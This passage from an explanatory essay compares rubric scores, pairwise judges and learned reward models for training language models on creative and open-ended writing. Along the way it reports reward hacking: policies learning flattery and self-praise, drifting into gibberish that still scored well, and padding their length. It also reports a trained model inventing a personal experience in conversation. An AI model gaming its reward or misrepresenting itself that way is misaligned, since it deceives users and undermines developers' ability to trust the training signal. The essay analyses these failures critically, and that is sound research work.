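| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11/12 = 0.92 |

The mean is 0.75, so training favours letters 1 and 4, especially letter 4. A developer who thinks letter 1 is better can raise the weight on length from 1 to 3. Letter 1 then scores 12/14, or 0.86, and letter 4 scores 11/14, or 0.79. With a learned reward model, the same change would require new labels.

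The formula also has two faults. It gives a dull memory of Elena the same score as a moving one, and once the policy has learned to write letters that meet all four criteria, every draft scores 1 and the advantages fall to zero. Partial credit delays the second fault. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the judge answer "yes", "part" or "no" for each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0.

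A more serious fault is that a letter's strengths can make up for any failing. Letter 3 outscores letter 2, although many mourners would rather receive a bland letter than be told to look on the bright side. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with vetoes, so that failing a critical criterion cancels the rest of the reward. If the remark about pain triggers a veto, letter 3's score drops to 0 and the group's mean drops to 0.58. That mean equals letter 2's score, so training no longer discourages the bland letter.

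Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The judge can then give letter 3 a low score because of the remark, whatever else the letter offers, and it gives one verdict per letter instead of four. But nobody can check how it weighed the criteria, and the scores may bunch together again.

### What rubrics added in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested both ways of using a rubric. They assembled about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. A language model used the reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The weighted sum gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model,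 wrote 16 answers to each question and learned from them with GRPO. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

The main baseline was the same judge giving a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall score worked best. In relative terms, it beat the baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

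The 7% is probably the more reliable figure, because the multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from the policy learning what that judge accepts.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

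| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Judge's score with a rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's score with a rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's score with a rubric, written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, the rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge expert knowledge, in either form. The importance labels made little difference. In another set of runs, rubrics scored 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them, while cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Having the right criteria may therefore matter more than weighting them well.

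It isn't clear how far this carries over to stories. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, and its rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, so a judge only has to look for that figure. A reference story wouldn't show that the lighthouse keeper's last log entry should be a joke, and "the ending is moving" is as hard to judge as the story itself. Gunjal and colleagues' results favour a rubric over a bare score, but they don't show that a rubric can replace training on preferences, because the study didn't test a learned reward model.

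### Rubrics for a more human voice

Huang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, used rubrics to train a language model for writing and emotional conversation. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both. They then trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on a little over 5,000 examples. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, higher than the 68.1 scored by DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The Qwen model gained about four points on each of two writing benchmarks and six on a test of emotional intelligence.

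The average slightly overstates the result because the largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. The study also has no run with a learned reward model or with a bare score, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from reinforcement learning on this kind of material.

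The rubrics covered style as well as content. Under one of them, Plain Narrative, responses score higher for short, simple sentences, concrete physical detail and restrained emotion, and lower for anything artificial or preachy. Huang and colleagues illustrate the result with answers to a question about when the model had felt most alive. The original model replied that it had no such experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with sentences such as "My body was a symphony of ache".

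The sample is as much evidence against the method as for it. Its prose is neither plain nor restrained, so the reward evidently let through much of what the rubric forbids. The trek is also made up, which would be fine in a story but in a conversation is a false statement about who is speaking. The rubric had no criterion against this, and a sum of criteria can only penalise faults that someone listed. Rubrics did not stop reward hacking either, and Huang and colleagues had to add a filter that gives zero to drafts containing flattery of the user or self-praise.

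They also found that training on one kind of rubric can hurt performance on another. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the model's scores by about six points on each of two instruction-following tests, while training only on instructions lowered its emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They therefore trained on strict instructions first and then on open-ended tasks, which kept most of the gains from both.

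### Scores against learned reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues directly compared a judge's scores with those of a learned reward model. For each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots, a large Qwen model looked at several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored answers on every item, and small programs checked items such as required keywords. The weighted average of these scores determined which of two answers was better, and a smaller Qwen model was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. In the comparison runs, either a learned reward model or the same judge without a checklist chose the better answer.

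| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (lenient marking) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (corrected for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
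| AlpacaEval (corrected for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The Skywork reward model did best on the last two, whose ordinary requests are closer to writing and conversation. Checklists are the safer choice because they were the only source of reward that improved the model on all five, but the paper's title overstates their advantage on open-ended tasks.

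When trained on bare scores (the column without a checklist), the policy got worse on four of the five benchmarks, even though the judge was about ten times the policy's size and each score was the average of 25 judgments. In one example, the judge graded translations of a greeting into Spanish and gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the same two answers 95 and 0.

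Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the more accurate scoring method didn't always produce the better policy. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, Skywork scored 89.9% on difficult chat questions and the checklist method 80.7%, yet training with the checklists improved instruction following more. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may not predict what a policy learns, so the accuracy figures in the debate over learned reward models should be read with caution.

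However, this experiment used the scores only to select the 40% of pairs with the largest score gaps and to pick the better answer in each. DPO did not use the size of the gap, and the policy generated no new drafts during training. The experiment therefore did not test whether the spacing of a judge's scores is good enough for GRPO.

Weng and colleagues come closer to testing it. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy several times on fresh drafts, changing only the reward. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics in advance, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the drafts. On WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing, the policy scored 50.4 before training.

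| Reward | WritingBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, no rubric | 53.2 | +2.8 |
| Rubric sum | 57.9 | +7.5 |
| Rubric sum and overall score | 58.4 | +8.0 |
| Rubric sum, overall score and program checks | 59.3 | +8.9 |
| Skywork reward model (a newer, smaller version) | 58.7 | +8.3 |

For writing, a single overall score was a poor reward, but scoring with a rubric did about as well as an existing learned reward model that Weng and colleagues downloaded. The 0.6 difference between the last two rows is small, because results varied by about 0.3 to 0.5 between runs. WritingBench also grades texts against criteria written for each prompt, which should, if anything, help the policies trained on rubrics. Scores had a clearer advantage on instructions that a program can check. Training with the full combination raised the IFEval result by 12.1 points, while training with the reward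 model lowered it by one.

Here too, a score's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a reward. On a newer version of RewardBench, the overall score chose the better answer 80.0% of the time and the rubric sum 77.0%, but training on the overall score improved the policy's writing far less. Perhaps an overall score works well for comparing two quite different answers but poorly for telling apart 16 similar drafts by one policy. Weng and colleagues did not try pairwise verdicts as a reward.

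### DeepSeek-V4 and the policy as judge

DeepSeek, the most prominent developer to back this view, came to it gradually. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its previous flagship model already judged its own answers to open-ended questions by voting among several verdicts, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. A few months later, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek reported that a judge trained to score answers individually could also rate a single answer with no others for comparison, about as well as the best public models.

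For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* uses the policy itself as the judge instead of a reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek assembled training data guided by rubrics and used reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek argues that this makes the scores more robust, because the model can reason when it evaluates, and that the model can generalise from a few human annotations.

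The argument is plausible, but DeepSeek publishes no ablation that substitutes a conventional reward model and keeps everything else the same. It describes its method in a single paragraph, with no sample rubric and no count of the annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 alongside DeepSeek-V4 as models whose developers use criteria of this kind, and notes that the documentation is often partial.

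In DeepSeek's tests of Chinese creative writing, the finished DeepSeek-V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on quality in 77.5% of comparisons. On the hardest prompts, it lost narrowly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, winning 45.9% of comparisons to Claude's 52.0%. These results show that a model trained this way can write well. But DeepSeek-V4 also differs from its rivals in size, data and architecture, and DeepSeek made the final model by combining more than ten specialist models, so the win rates can't show how much the judge contributed.

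The closest published test of the idea is again in medicine. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' rubrics. In one run a frozen copy of the model judged the answers, and in the other the policy judged its own answers as it trained. The score on HealthBench's hardest questions, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.446 with the frozen judge and to 0.500 with the policy as judge. Letting the policy judge itself also cut the time per training step by up to 30%.

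Ye and colleagues had the policy score its own answers, and its agreement with physicians did not decline during training. Unlike DeepSeek, they did not train the model to judge. The original model was a generous marker, giving its own answers 0.288 on the hardest questions where GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147, but generosity that applies equally to every draft does not change how the drafts compare.

The answers grew until they reached the length limit, and became more complete but less concise, clear and readable. A longer answer can meet more of a physician's criteria, so the rubric rewarded length much more reliably than clarity.

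## The case for comparing drafts in pairs

In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the judge's overall score picked the better of two answers 80% of the time, yet it was a poor reward for writing. Supporters of pairwise verdicts would blame the question the judge had to answer. To give the storm story 7 out of 10, a judge must first decide what a 7 is, and it must decide this again for every draft because it reads each one alone. If its standard shifts between drafts, the reward changes as if the stories themselves differed. A judge asked which of two drafts is better needs no such standard, because it can compare them directly.

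*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a widely recognized principle that people and language models judge more reliably when they compare than when they give marks. It relies on earlier work for this claim and doesn't test it. *Writing-Zero*, by Jia and colleagues at Alibaba, quotes a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in literature. The saying only partly supports comparing drafts, because if no story is best in an absolute sense, readers may also disagree about which of two is better. Comparison removes the error from a drifting scale, but differences of taste remain.

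Comparison also suits GRPO, which uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If all four condolence letters in a group are bad, training still reinforces the best one, but this also happens when the judge scores each letter separately.

### Counting wins

The simplest way to turn verdicts into a reward is to compare every pair in the group and count. The *win-rate reward* of draft i in a group of G drafts is

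R_i = (number of other drafts that i beats) / (G − 1)

Suppose a judge compares the four lighthouse stories and its verdicts agree on the order A, B, C, D.

| Draft | Beats | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the log entry) | B, C, D | 1 | +1/2 |
| B (the storm) | C, D | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| C (the explained ending) | D | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| D (unfinished) | none | 0 | −1/2 |

With the scores 9, 7, 7 and 1, training mildly encouraged both B and C. With pairwise comparisons, it encourages B and discourages C because C ends with a sermon.

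The mean reward here is 1/2, as it is for any group in which every comparison has a winner. A group of G drafts contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair produces one win. Each draft's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1, so the rewards add up to G/2, or 1/2 per draft on average. A policy whose writing has improved a lot still averages 1/2, because the drafts being compared have all come from the improved policy. A developer therefore can't track progress from the reward and needs a held-out judge, one not used in training, to see whether the writing has improved.

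The rewards are also evenly spaced whenever the verdicts form a clean ranking. D loses no more by breaking off halfway than it would by being a good story slightly worse than C. The standard deviation is then always the same for a given group size:

std = √[(G + 1) / (12(G − 1))]

For four drafts the standard deviation is 0.37, and dividing by it turns the last column into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Because this constant is the same for every group, the division doesn't cause the harm it can cause with pointwise scores. But ranking already has a similar effect, since four nearly equal stories receive the same rewards as four very unequal ones. If readers could put B and C in either order, the gap of 1/3 between them is arbitrary.

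Asking the judge about the same pair several times can make the gap in rewards better reflect how close the drafts are. Suppose the judge prefers B to C in six verdicts out of ten, so B gets 0.6 of a win and C gets 0.4. Their rewards become 0.53 and 0.47, and the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07. This works only if the judge's verdicts vary when two drafts are close. If the judge always prefers drafts with storms, B will get the full win every time, however slight the difference in quality.

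Counting wins worked for picking stories in Motwani and colleagues' first experiment, but as a training reward it needs a great many verdicts.

### One draft as the yardstick

In *Writing-Zero*, published in June 2025, Jia and colleagues cut the comparisons to about one per draft. They first built a judge, mostly for Chinese writing. They started with about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, 30,000 of them on writing, and trained a conventional learned reward model on the full set. They then used that model to score the writing pairs and kept the roughly 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other.

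They next showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 of these pairs, each in both orders, and asked it to write principles, a critique and a score for each text. They kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the recorded preference both times. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples counting both orders. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned the format from these examples.

Reinforcement learning then taught the judge to agree with the recorded preferences. For each pair, the judge writes criteria suited to those two texts, critiques both texts, and scores each from 0 to 10. The reward is +1 when the preferred text scores at least two points higher, and −1 when the other text scores higher. To encourage decisive verdicts, a smaller lead for the preferred text earns only part of the reward, such as 0.25 for half a point.

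The judge scores both texts in a single side-by-side reading, and the policy's reward depends only on which score is higher.

To train the policy, the algorithm picks one draft from the group at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the drafts with it. A draft that beats the reference receives +1 and any other draft −1. The algorithm uses these numbers directly as the advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. Jia and colleagues considered using the best draft from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy would soon write better drafts than that one. A reference drawn from the current group improves along with the policy.

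This is a noisy version of the win-rate reward that takes less compute. If every other draft in the group took a turn as the reference, draft i's average reward would be its wins minus its losses, divided by G − 1, which equals 2R_i − 1. For the four stories, that gives +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, exactly twice the advantages in the win-rate table. A single reference gives a cruder reward. With B as the reference, C and D both receive −1, although one is a decent story and the other has no ending.

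### Do the rewards average zero?

Jia and colleagues argue that their method needs no normalization because the advantages have an expected value of zero. This expected value is an average over many random choices of reference. The advantages in a single group needn't add up to zero, since a strong reference beats nearly every draft. The claim also depends on the result when the reference is compared with itself. The formula gives +1 only to a draft that scores strictly higher than the reference, so the reference gets −1 if the judge gives two copies of the same text equal scores.

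| Reference | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The four sums average −1, so the average reward per draft is −1/4. In general it is −1/G, or about −0.06 for a group of 16. Excluding the reference changes the sums to −3, −1, +1 and +3, which average exactly zero. *Writing-Zero* describes comparing the reference with all the drafts in the group. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, describes the same method as comparing the reference with every other draft. That would make the claim true on this point.

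Ties are a second leak. If a share t of the other drafts tie with the reference, each of those drafts gets −1 whichever of the two is shown to be the reference, and the average falls to

−[1 + (G − 1)t] / G

when the reference also counts against itself. With 16 drafts and one tie in five, that is −0.25. Exact ties are probably rare when the judge can use decimals. But in one version the judge votes twice and a draft has to win both votes, so a split vote has the same effect as a tie. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a draft with a split vote should receive 0 instead.

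A filter corrects much of this. Training skips any prompt for which the absolute value of the summed rewards exceeds 0.6 times the group size, because such a group mostly reflects an unusually strong or weak reference. With 16 drafts, a consistent judge and no ties, the filter keeps only references ranked from 5th to 13th, which discards 7 prompts in 16. The remaining sums are spread evenly from −8 to +8 and average zero, even when the reference's comparison with itself is counted. With ties, the filter reduces the shift but doesn't remove it.

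The claim that the average is zero is therefore nearly right, and the small error probably does little harm. An equal push against every draft mostly cancels out over many samples, because a policy can't make everything it writes less likely, so the push adds more noise than bias. The penalty for ties is more harmful because it mainly affects drafts that the judge can't separate from the reference. Subtracting the group's actual mean, as GRPO does, would remove the overall shift with almost no extra computation.

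### A less accurate judge and a better writer

Jia and colleagues tested their judge on pairs with known preferences before using it. They used a creative set of 1,036 pairs, which covers essays, workplace copy and literary writing, and an everyday set of 831 pairs, which covers things like text messages and social media posts.

| Source of the verdict | Creative writing | Everyday writing | RewardBench |
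|---|---|---|---|
| Their learned reward model | 64.7% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Their pairwise judge | 57.5% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| Skywork reward model (27 billion parameters) | 56.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 53.0% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

The judge was less accurate than the learned reward model everywhere it was tested. The judge was trained on about 10,000 pairs and the reward model on 200,000, which may explain the gap. Jia and colleagues also stopped training the judge early. They discarded any pair on which its attempts were all right or all wrong, since it could learn nothing from those, and eventually this removed more than 95% of the pairs. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the judge's accuracy on creative writing to 59.2%, still well below the reward model's.

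They then trained two policies with each reward. One started from a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they called the version trained with the pairwise judge Writing-Zero. The other started from a model already fine-tuned on instructions and reasoning.

| Starting model and reward | WritingBench (public) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
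| Base model, learned reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model, before training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, learned reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Which reward is better depends on the test. On the in-house test, the pairwise judge wins from both starting points, by a full point when training starts from the base model. On WritingBench, the public benchmark, the learned reward model wins from both. Jia and colleagues attribute its score of 8.87 from the base model to reward hacking, because some of that policy's answers had turned into gibberish, and they cross the figure out. If a policy that often writes gibberish can get the highest score in the table, WritingBench is a doubtful test, and the results that Weng and colleagues obtained on it are weaker evidence too. But gibberish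 doesn't explain the result for the fine-tuned policies, where Jia and colleagues report no collapse and the learned reward model still led by 0.09.

The in-house test also has a weakness. Its scores on 211 requests come from another learned reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences between earlier answers to the same requests. They report a strong correlation with human judgements but give no figure. Their main result therefore depends on a learned reward model, though they distrust such models as rewards. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because neither policy was trained against that model and so neither had learned to exploit its errors.

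The human comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only the fine-tuned policies, where the gap was small. On 166 requests, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times against the policy trained with the learned reward model. Ignoring ties, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five. The policy trained with the pairwise judge also beat its own starting model 47 times and lost 13, a split that chance would rarely produce. So training with the pairwise judge improved the writing, but it is unclear whether it did so more than training with the learned reward model.

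A judge that is wrong on more than four creative pairs in ten can still train a writing model if its mistakes are random, because the better of two drafts still gains on average. With rewards of +1 and −1 and an accuracy of 57.5%, the expected reward for the better draft is 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15. At 64.7% it would be 0.29. The weaker judge's signal is then about half as strong but points in the same direction, and more drafts can make up the difference. Mistakes that always favour the same fault don't average out, and the policy learns the fault. A learned reward model with fewer but more regular mistakes could therefore give worse training. This would explain the results for the base model, though *Writing-Zero* doesn't test it directly.

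The experiment also changed both the reward signal and the training algorithm. GRPO trained on the learned reward model's scores, while the new algorithm, with its random reference and filter, trained on the pairwise verdicts. No run had the same judge score drafts one at a time, so the gain could come from the comparison, the written critique or the filter.

### Keeping the judge up to date in Kimi K2

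A month later, Moonshot AI used pairwise judging to train a far larger model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a training loop in which the model writes several drafts for a prompt, then acts as judge and ranks them by comparing pairs. It judges them against three kinds of rubric: core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to block reward hacking, and rubrics written by Moonshot's data team cover particular kinds of instruction. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) gives clarity and relevance as an example of a core criterion, and takes the system as evidence that rough categories can be enough for training on qualitative work.

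Moonshot can make a criterion in these rubrics mandatory, but otherwise the judge may weigh it against its own assessment of quality. Comparing drafts in pairs makes this easier, because the judge only has to decide which of two drafts has the better mix of clarity and creativity, without settling how much each should count in every possible draft.

The published description gives no formula for turning the ranking into a reward, but it does give the update. For each draft, training tries to shrink the quantity

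(r − r̄ − τ log(π_new / π_old))²

where r is the draft's reward, r̄ the group's mean, and π_new and π_old the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the draft. The constant τ controls how cautious the update is. The expression reaches zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. If the rewards were win rates and τ were 1, training would aim to make story A about 1.65 times as likely as before and story D about 0.61 times. There is no division by a standard deviation.

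Moonshot's most distinctive step is to keep training the judge while the policy learns. Stories have no answer key that could correct the judge, so Moonshot continually updates it using the policy's answers to other tasks, which a program can mark. If the judge prefers a wrong solution to a correct one, for example, the program exposes the mistake. Moonshot argues that the judge's improvement carries over to tasks without a checkable answer.

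Training on checkable tasks may somewhat improve how the judge evaluates writing, because a judge that reads more carefully, or is less easily impressed by a confident tone, should do better with any text. But the judge can't learn from a mathematics problem that a joke in a log entry makes a better ending than a sermon, or that a mourner would rather not hear about the bright side. For that kind of taste, it depends on the rubrics and the earlier preference data.

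In the same system, Moonshot samples drafts with a lot of randomness early in training and less later, because creative tasks need varied drafts at first and consistent ones at the end. Variety is especially valuable when a judge compares drafts, since comparing four similar drafts provides little information. Moonshot also sets a length limit for each type of task and penalizes drafts that exceed it.

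On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, an automatic benchmark, the finished model had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4, both without extended reasoning. Those two were strong models in mid-2025 but are long out of date. As with DeepSeek-V4's win rates, the figure can't show how much the judging contributed.

Moonshot published *Kimi K3* (2026), the successor to its Kimi K2 report, in July 2026. The abstract lists general tasks alongside coding and agentic work as areas for reinforcement learning, but does not give the source of the reward for subjective tasks. Kimi K3's strong overall results are therefore not evidence for or against Kimi K2's loop.

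### A judge rewarded for agreeing with itself

Ou and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, don't even use checkable tasks. Their method, self-examining reinforcement learning (SERL), has an ordinary Qwen model with 8 billion parameters write four drafts and judge them. The model gives four verdicts on each of the six pairs, two in each order, for a total of 24 verdicts per prompt. Each draft's reward is its number of wins divided by the total number of verdicts.

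Dividing by all the verdicts, instead of only those that involve the draft, makes the rewards smaller. If the verdicts give a consistent ranking, the four stories get 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 instead of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. SERL then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, which cancels this difference in scale, so the advantages are the same as with the win-rate reward.

The judge is also rewarded for its verdicts. The drafts are ranked by their wins, and each verdict gets +1 if its winner ranks above its loser, −1 if it ranks below and 0 if the two are level. Suppose the judge prefers B to C three times out of four and B ends up ahead. Three verdicts get +1 and the fourth gets −1, so the model learns to judge more as it usually does. This should reduce random error, but the reward uses no outside standard, so a judge that always preferred drafts with storms in them would still get full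 marks.

Ou and colleagues also found that drafts kept getting longer if they did nothing about length. When training on summaries, the average passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, against about 600 with their remedy. The remedy counts a win only if the two drafts are within about 20% of each other in length, and gives a shorter winner more credit. A 270-word story that beats a 300-word one gets 300/270, or 1.11 wins. Comparisons that fail the length test add nothing to either draft's wins but still count in the denominator. A draft much shorter or longer than all its rivals therefore gets a reward of zero, as if it had lost every comparison, even if it is the best of the four.

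The main result is on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-corrected win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90% after a few dozen training steps. Both the judge's own reward and swapping the order of the drafts seem to matter, since the win rate reached only 54.50% without the first and 54.01% without the second. A Qwen model four times the size of the trained model scored 62.16%.

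The evidence for stories is thinner. GPT-4o judged each pair of stories in both orders and preferred SERL's to the original model's 61.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. SERL won 55.2% and 56.7% against two older methods in which the model scores its drafts one at a time. Against Online-DPO, in which the model also compares its own drafts in pairs, it won 50.5%, nearly a draw. We would expect this pattern if comparing drafts helped and the rest of SERL added little for fiction. But to keep out external signals, Ou and colleagues had removed the supervised training that the two scoring methods normally start with, which may have weakened their results.

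GPT-4o's verdicts are also open to doubt. Before any SERL training, the 8-billion-parameter model already beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of the story comparisons GPT-4o judged. Few readers would expect a small open model to write better fiction than a leading commercial one that often. GPT-4o may have favored some feature common in the Qwen models' writing, and SERL may have trained them to produce more of it.

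### Writing the rubric after seeing both drafts

The systems described so far either train a judge or use the policy as the judge. The Open Rubric System, which Jia and colleagues introduced in February 2026, changes only the judge's instructions, not its weights. The judge is an existing Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. A long guideline, called a meta-rubric, covers how to choose criteria, how to weight them and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair, the judge first lists the important differences between the drafts and then writes criteria that fit those differences. It gives a verdict on each criterion, from −2 if the first draft is much worse to +2 if it is much better. A separate program then computes s, the weighted average of these verdicts, as it would for an ordinary rubric.

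Suppose a judge compares A, the story with the log entry, and C, the story with the explained ending. It might note that A leaves its ending unexplained while C spells everything out, and it could then write three criteria. The first, with weight 3, is whether the ending leaves readers to work out its meaning, and A gets +2 for being much better. The second, with weight 2, is whether the prose is well made, and A gets 0 because the stories are equal. The third, with weight 1, is whether the meaning is clear on a first reading, and A gets −1 for being slightly worse. The weighted average is (6 + 0 − 1)/6 = 0.83 in A's favour. Unlike a plain win, this result shows how large A's lead is and which criteria produced it. A rubric written before anyone saw the drafts might have had no criterion about explaining the symbol.

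During training, the system compares each draft with a reference draft, as in *Writing-Zero*, and uses s as the main part of the reward. Programs add or subtract points for requirements they can check, such as length or format. In the accuracy tests, the judge compares each pair in both orders and records a tie if its preferences conflict.

Jia and colleagues compared this with a version that uses the same guideline but scores one answer at a time, the test missing from *Writing-Zero*. Across four benchmarks of choosing the better answer, pairwise judging averaged 89.4% accuracy and pointwise judging 86.1%. The gap was wider, 82.3% to 76.2%, on a Chinese set of preferences about everyday requests. On that set, leaving out the list of differences lowered pairwise accuracy to 80.6%, and writing the criteria from the prompt alone lowered it to 75.5%. A good part of the advantage seems to come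 from seeing how the drafts differ before choosing the criteria.

The wording of the guideline mattered even more. Jia and colleagues had refined it by automated search, keeping the edits that brought the judge's verdicts closest to human preferences on about 2,000 pairs. With the original guideline, pairwise judging scored 74.6% on the Chinese set, lower than pointwise judging with the refined guideline. A developer may therefore do better with a good rubric and pointwise scores than with a mediocre rubric and comparisons.

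Finally, they trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards.

| Benchmark | Learned reward model | Pointwise rubric | Pairwise rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Judgemark (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
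| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

This is much closer to a fair test of comparing drafts against scoring them, and comparing leads by 1.9 points. More than half of that lead comes from Judgemark, and a policy trained on detailed comparisons may well learn something about judging without writing any better. Without Judgemark, the averages are 74.6 for the learned reward model, 74.4 for the pointwise rubric and 75.6 for the pairwise one. None of the five benchmarks requires the policy to write a story or a letter. On EQ-Bench, the closest of them to a sensitive conversation, the pairwise reward did slightly worse than the other two.

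## Which signal trains a better writer

In the Open Rubric System's three-way test, comparisons did slightly better than scores, but the test didn't show why. The results of Weng and colleagues and of *Writing-Zero* suggest that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better writer, so the obvious explanation, that comparisons are more accurate, may not be the right one.

Accuracy on fixed pairs measures how often a judge puts two texts in the right order, but not how far apart it places them. The texts also usually come from several models, so they tend to differ more than eight drafts by a single policy do.

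### Right order, almost no signal

Suppose training has gone well and the policy now writes four finished, competent lighthouse stories. The judge gives each of them 8 out of 10, so every advantage is zero. A developer can get finer scores from the same judge by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this on a scale from 0 to 9. The four stories might then get 8.02, 8.01, 8.00 and 7.97. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean turns these into advantages of +0.02, +0.01, 0 and −0.03, which hardly change the policy even if the judge has ranked the stories exactly as most readers would.

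Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theorem. They define the *reward variance* for a prompt as

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two drafts that the policy writes independently and E is the average over such pairs. For the four scores above it is 0.00035. The theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the policy's average quality by a given amount. That time is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes the minimum ten times longer. When rewards barely differ, the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) almost vanishes. The proof shows that it can't recover quickly either, because the quantities that govern its growth are also close to zero.

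A second theorem covers a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Training such a policy can take arbitrarily long even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Training can also be fast with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, provided that it gives one good answer a far higher reward than all the others.

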